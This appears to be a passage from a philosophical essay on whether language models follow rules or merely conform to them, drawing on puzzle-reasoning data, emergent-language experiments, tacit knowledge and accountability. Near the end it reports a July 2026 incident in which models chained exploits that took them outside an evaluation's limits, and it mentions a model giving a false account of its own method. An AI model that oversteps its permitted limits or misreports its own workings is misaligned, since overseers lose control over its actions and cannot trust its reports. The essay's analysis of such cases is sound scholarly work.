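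Unlike that rover, a model doesn't always reason for the same length of time. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. Each cell in the table shows the average number of tokens the model produced and the percentage of puzzles it solved.

| Model | Trivial | Easy for people | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4,154 (83.8%) | 10,180 (69.5%) | 17,274 (58.1%) | 19,862 (5.7%) |
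| Qwen3 235B | 10,257 (69.5%) | 19,033 (44.8%) | 23,104 (21.0%) | 23,609 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,695 (77.1%) | 20,633 (53.3%) | 27,038 (44.8%) | 36,787 (0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10,602 (77.1%) | 29,714 (56.2%) | 43,751 (41.0%) | 61,307 (1.0%) |

Every model thought longer about harder puzzles, so when it stops depends on something related to difficulty. In this respect the models are more like the player who speeds up as her time runs out than like Nadia, who always moves at once. This is also some evidence that they have a competence and not just a disposition to stop, though a person would want to know whether the extra thinking was worthwhile.

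Qwen3 235B used more than twice as many tokens as GPT-5 on the trivial puzzles and solved fewer of them. Berdoz and colleagues found that the extra tokens mostly went into checking. They also cite studies from 2025 that found models overthinking trivial problems, reasoning at length about questions that lack necessary information, and abandoning promising lines of thought too soon. Another study they cite found that models reason less as puzzles get close to being too hard for them. Giving up early is sensible if more thought wouldn't help, so this isn't necessarily a defect.

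Kimi K2 did the opposite on the hard puzzles. It used about 14,000 tokens for each trivial puzzle it solved and about six million for each hard one, calculated by dividing its average number of tokens by its success rate. If it had stopped after a few thousand tokens on hard puzzles, it would have lost almost nothing. But it would have had to detect early that it could not solve a puzzle, and if that took further reasoning, it would have had to stop that reasoning at some point too.

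## Whether a machine follows rules or only conforms to them

A competence must be able to go wrong, and philosophers who deny that machines follow rules usually think that the standard of correctness must in some sense belong to the performer, as it seems to when a person notices her own mistake. When Kimi K2 spends sixty thousand tokens on a puzzle it can't solve, it seems to be thinking for too long, but people chose the puzzle and decided that tokens were worth saving. Similarly, nobody supposes that a kettle that takes ten minutes to boil is failing by its own standards rather than ours.

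### A place among others

On a common reading of Wittgenstein, a rule has force only within a practice in which people learn it, apply it and correct one another. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026) adopt this reading in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*. Their program is meant to continue a series of datasets in the same way, but it chooses between continuations with a scoring formula that they wrote. This is a reason to doubt that a machine can supply the standard for a correct continuation.

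Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this reading to language models. He argues that however capable the model is, only the person talking to it determines whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for what happens when someone acts on the output, and the output has no standing in the conversation until a person takes it up, even if only to reject it.

Fenoglio relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing oneself to it, and that speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. A pupil who says that 68 + 57 = 125 has also committed herself to 125 − 57 = 68, and her classmates can hold her to it. If a model gets the same sum wrong, people can call the output wrong, but on Fenoglio's view the mistake isn't the model's own because the model never made a commitment. A machine could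 therefore match every regularity in arithmetic without following the rule for addition.

Performing better wouldn't make a machine a rule-follower, just as playing brilliantly in the park doesn't put anyone in the national team. Fenoglio's criterion is "not behavioral but positional". To follow a rule, one must have a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction one's performances.

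Fenoglio also describes the practice as one where others can evaluate and correct what one does. Taken literally, this description fits language models, since people evaluate and correct their outputs throughout training. To exclude them, he must also require that participants assess one another and bear the consequences when an assessment goes against them. A model can tell a user that her sum is wrong, but Fenoglio would treat this as one more output for humans to evaluate.

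Fenoglio supports his view with Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines how it should apply a rule to new cases. But the same argument applies to a whole community, so if it shows that models don't follow rules, it seems to show that people don't either. If shared practice still settles what people mean, Fenoglio needs another reason to exclude a model trained on the records of that practice, and that reason has to be accountability.

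Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position in the practice, and denies only that a machine could acquire one on its own. Strangely, if a new law made a model liable for its sums, with a fund to pay damages, the model might begin to follow the rule for addition on the day the law took effect, although it would compute exactly as it did the day before. Fenoglio could accept this, because a metal disc can also become a coin without any change in the metal. But the two walkers at the fork differed in *why* they turned left, and no change in the law would have meant that the one who liked the woods was following the signpost.

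### Agents that invent a code

Perhaps machines can supply the practice themselves, as *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) argues about artificial agents that develop a signalling code while training together. Each agent's partner serves as the "others" that Wittgenstein seems to require. The reward is a public test of correctness, because the agents lose reward when they misunderstand each other.

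*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) reports an experiment that helps to show how much such a practice involves. Its agents are small neural networks that start with no language. Each agent has a private number, 0, 1 or 2, which it sees only at the start of a ten-step game. At every step it sends one of seven signals, one of which is silence, and takes actions that depend on its own number and its partner's. The agents acted correctly on the partner's number 91 per cent of the time when they could signal, compared with a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, when they could not.

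The reward depends on the actions and doesn't specify which signal stands for which number. Ten pairs of agents trained separately, and no two arrived at the same code. When Wu and Xiao combined agents from different pairs, the signals didn't help on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations they made things worse. So the same signal can be right in one pair and wrong in another, and no human decided which. A researcher who takes a signal to mean 2 has misread it if the partner has learned to treat it as 0. People can therefore only find out what the code is, which counts against Fenoglio's claim that only human receivers settle what is correct. It also counts against his view that conventions among language models are stable patterns which become norms only when people take them up.

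The agents also learned to respond to errors in their own messages. Wu and Xiao gave each agent an echo of its last signal, and sometimes altered the echo at random. Speaking carried a small penalty. When the researchers forced a false echo, the agent became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, and its new signal improved the partner's accuracy by about 11 points compared with an unrelated signal. Agents trained with echoes from other games didn't react this way. In another version, an agent's number sometimes changed early in the game, after it had sent signals about the old one. Where the researchers could distinguish a signal for the new number from a repeat of the old signal, the agent almost always signalled the new number.

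A thermostat also compares a reading with a target and adjusts the temperature, but a person sets the target. Wu and Xiao argue that their agents differ because each compares the echo with a signal it selected itself, using a code it learned and nobody specified.

This difference is real but limited. The designers still chose the goal of the game, and Wu and Xiao's agents can't dispute whether coordination is worth achieving. Fenoglio similarly objects that in another type of AI system, an engineer fixes in advance what is relevant, whereas people in a practice can dispute it. The agents' weights also stay fixed after training, so a later misunderstanding lowers their score but they learn nothing from it.

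The experiment is also a poor model for arithmetic. In it, any code is correct as long as both agents use it. If the agents were rewarded only for agreeing about sums, they could both answer 5 to 68 + 57 and still receive the full reward. Language models avoid this problem because their training uses human texts and human judgements of what is correct. But then the standard comes from human practice, and it is again unclear whether the model has joined that practice or has only been shaped by it.

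### A cause that many answers share

Another way to distinguish following a rule from conforming to it is to look at what produces the behaviour. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses this example to show how little conformity explains. A traditional program, by contrast, may store a rule as text and look it up. Budding argues that a language model can have what the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge, which lies between merely conforming to a rule and storing it as text.

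Suppose a network answers "Paris" to many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. It may have memorised an answer to each question, or a single internal structure, which Davies calls a causal common factor, may help produce all the answers. Networks of these two kinds could behave identically until somebody interferes with them. Changing one memorised answer affects only that answer, whereas changing the common factor changes all the answers about the tower and no others. Only the network with the common factor has tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

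Davies thought that typical neural networks couldn't qualify. He held that inputs with similar meanings must share an identical property that sends them through the same process, but a network represents the word "coffee" a little differently in each context. Budding replies that similar representations are enough if the network processes them in the same way.

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts stored in GPT-J, an early language model. An edit might make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Later researchers found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so Meng's method may not have located the common factor. The feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 6 and 9 is perhaps a clearer case,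 because it also helps the model date a journal volume, and replacing it changed the date as predicted.

Tacit knowledge gives a definite sense to the idea that a model answers as it does *because of* a rule, without appealing to a community or the law, but it doesn't supply a standard of correctness. After a successful edit, a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome as systematically as it used to place it in Paris, and in each case a common factor explains its answers. Smith, who never carries, may also have a single mechanism behind all his sums. An engineer who found that mechanism could predict Smith's answers, but wouldn't learn from it that he ought to give different ones. Budding doesn't claim that tacit knowledge supplies such a standard, and she explicitly leaves aside whether it is knowledge in any stronger sense.

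### Ryle's alternative

Ryle would have judged a machine by what it can do, though not by a single performance. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, cite him in reply to Noam Chomsky's criticism that language models are mere pattern predictors. They take Ryle to hold that behaviour, not some hidden structure, is the sign of intellectual capacity. In their experiment, small GPT-2 models learned ordinary English more easily than English written backwards, but they trained only one model in each condition, so the evidence is weak. Even a firm result would show only what a model learns easily, not whether it has a skill.

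A test closer to Ryle's view would assess range, flexibility and self-correction. To test addition, the examiner might use longer numbers, put the sum into an unfamiliar story, or slip a wrong digit into the working to see whether the performer notices.

### One wrong sum

Suppose a calculator, a language model and a pupil all add 4,785 and 3,648 and get 8,333. The right answer is 8,433. Each has failed to carry the 1 into the hundreds column. The table compares how they normally do on three tests.

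| Test | Calculator | Trained model | Pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it sensitive to new cases? | Yes, up to the length of its display | Yes, but often less reliably with numbers longer than those in its training | Yes, though she tires and slips |
| Does it correct its own errors? | No | Sometimes, if it checks its work | Sometimes, if she checks her work |
| Is it answerable to others? | No, but its maker or owner may be | It can reply to a challenge, but people bear the consequences | Yes |

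A working calculator does much better than the pupil on the first test, sensitivity to new cases. It has probably never been given this pair of numbers before, and it will get nearly every such sum right. If this test were enough, calculators would be better rule-followers than most children.

The second test separates the pupil from the calculator. The pupil can check her sum by subtracting 3,648 from 8,333. When she gets 4,685 instead of 4,785, she can go back to look for the error. The calculator can do this subtraction too, but only if somebody enters it, and it does nothing about the mismatch. An engineer could add a circuit that runs the check and repeats the sum if the check fails, but it would be odd to say that this one circuit made the calculator a rule-follower. The calculator would still lack flexibility. The pupil can also check by rounding or counting, and she can suspect that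 the check itself went wrong. A language model can try several checks in writing, so it is closer to the pupil here. But when Sinha and colleagues tested models without written reasoning, the models made more errors if their context contained their own earlier errors.

For the third test, a teacher asks a pupil why there is a 3 in the hundreds column. The pupil may admit that she forgot to carry or insist that the teacher has misread a 4. A model can give either reply. Its account of its method may be false, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was, but people also misdescribe how they do sums. Fenoglio would say that the pupil and the model differ in what follows from their replies. If a shop overcharges a customer because of a model's sum, the customer complains to the shop, not to the model.

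The tests give different results for Smith. He never carries, and going over his work doesn't help, so by the first two tests he isn't following the rule for addition at all. But he is in an arithmetic class, accepts that his teacher may mark him wrong, and is trying to do what she taught. By the answerability test, then, he is following the rule badly, which is how most people would describe him.

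Suppose a bookkeeper shipwrecked alone on an island still keeps accounts of her stores. She handles new sums and catches her own slips, but has nobody to answer to. Fenoglio could say that she keeps the position she had before the wreck. But if everyone else in the world then died, it is hard to believe that her slips would stop being mistakes. A defender of answerability might require only that she once had a place among people who corrected her. But a trained model was also corrected in the past, so the defender would have to explain why her history counts and the model's doesn't.

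### Whose standard it is

The regress has ended in all three cases, and the tests disagree about what makes the 3 in the hundreds column *wrong*.

The calculator's standard is what its makers and users want from it, while the pupil's is the rule she is trying to follow. She didn't invent that rule. Like everyone who learns to add, she got it from somebody else, so Wu and Xiao's contrast with the thermostat doesn't help with addition. It seems more promising to say that a standard is the pupil's own if she uses it to judge her answers, even when nobody has complained. On this view, a model has a standard of its own to the extent that it finds and repairs its errors in many different kinds of case, and current models do this to some degree. Whether anyone can hold the model to that standard is a separate question, and there Fenoglio's description of present arrangements looks accurate.

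When two standards conflict, how we judge a machine's behavior depends on whose standard we use. Fenoglio discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, pursuing a narrow benchmark goal, chained together exploits that took them outside the limits of the evaluation. This was resourceful if judged only by the goal they had been given, but a serious failure by the standard of what the evaluators wanted. Fenoglio argues that the models adopted no goal of their own and that people remain accountable for what happened.

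He is right about accountability, but his point doesn't depend on denying that the models follow rules. Bookkeepers certainly follow rules, and an employer may still have to pay for their mistakes. The denial also doesn't help anyone predict what a model will do next. To predict that, engineers have to find out which pattern its weights will extend to new cases, either by testing the model on some or by looking for the kind of structure that Budding describes.
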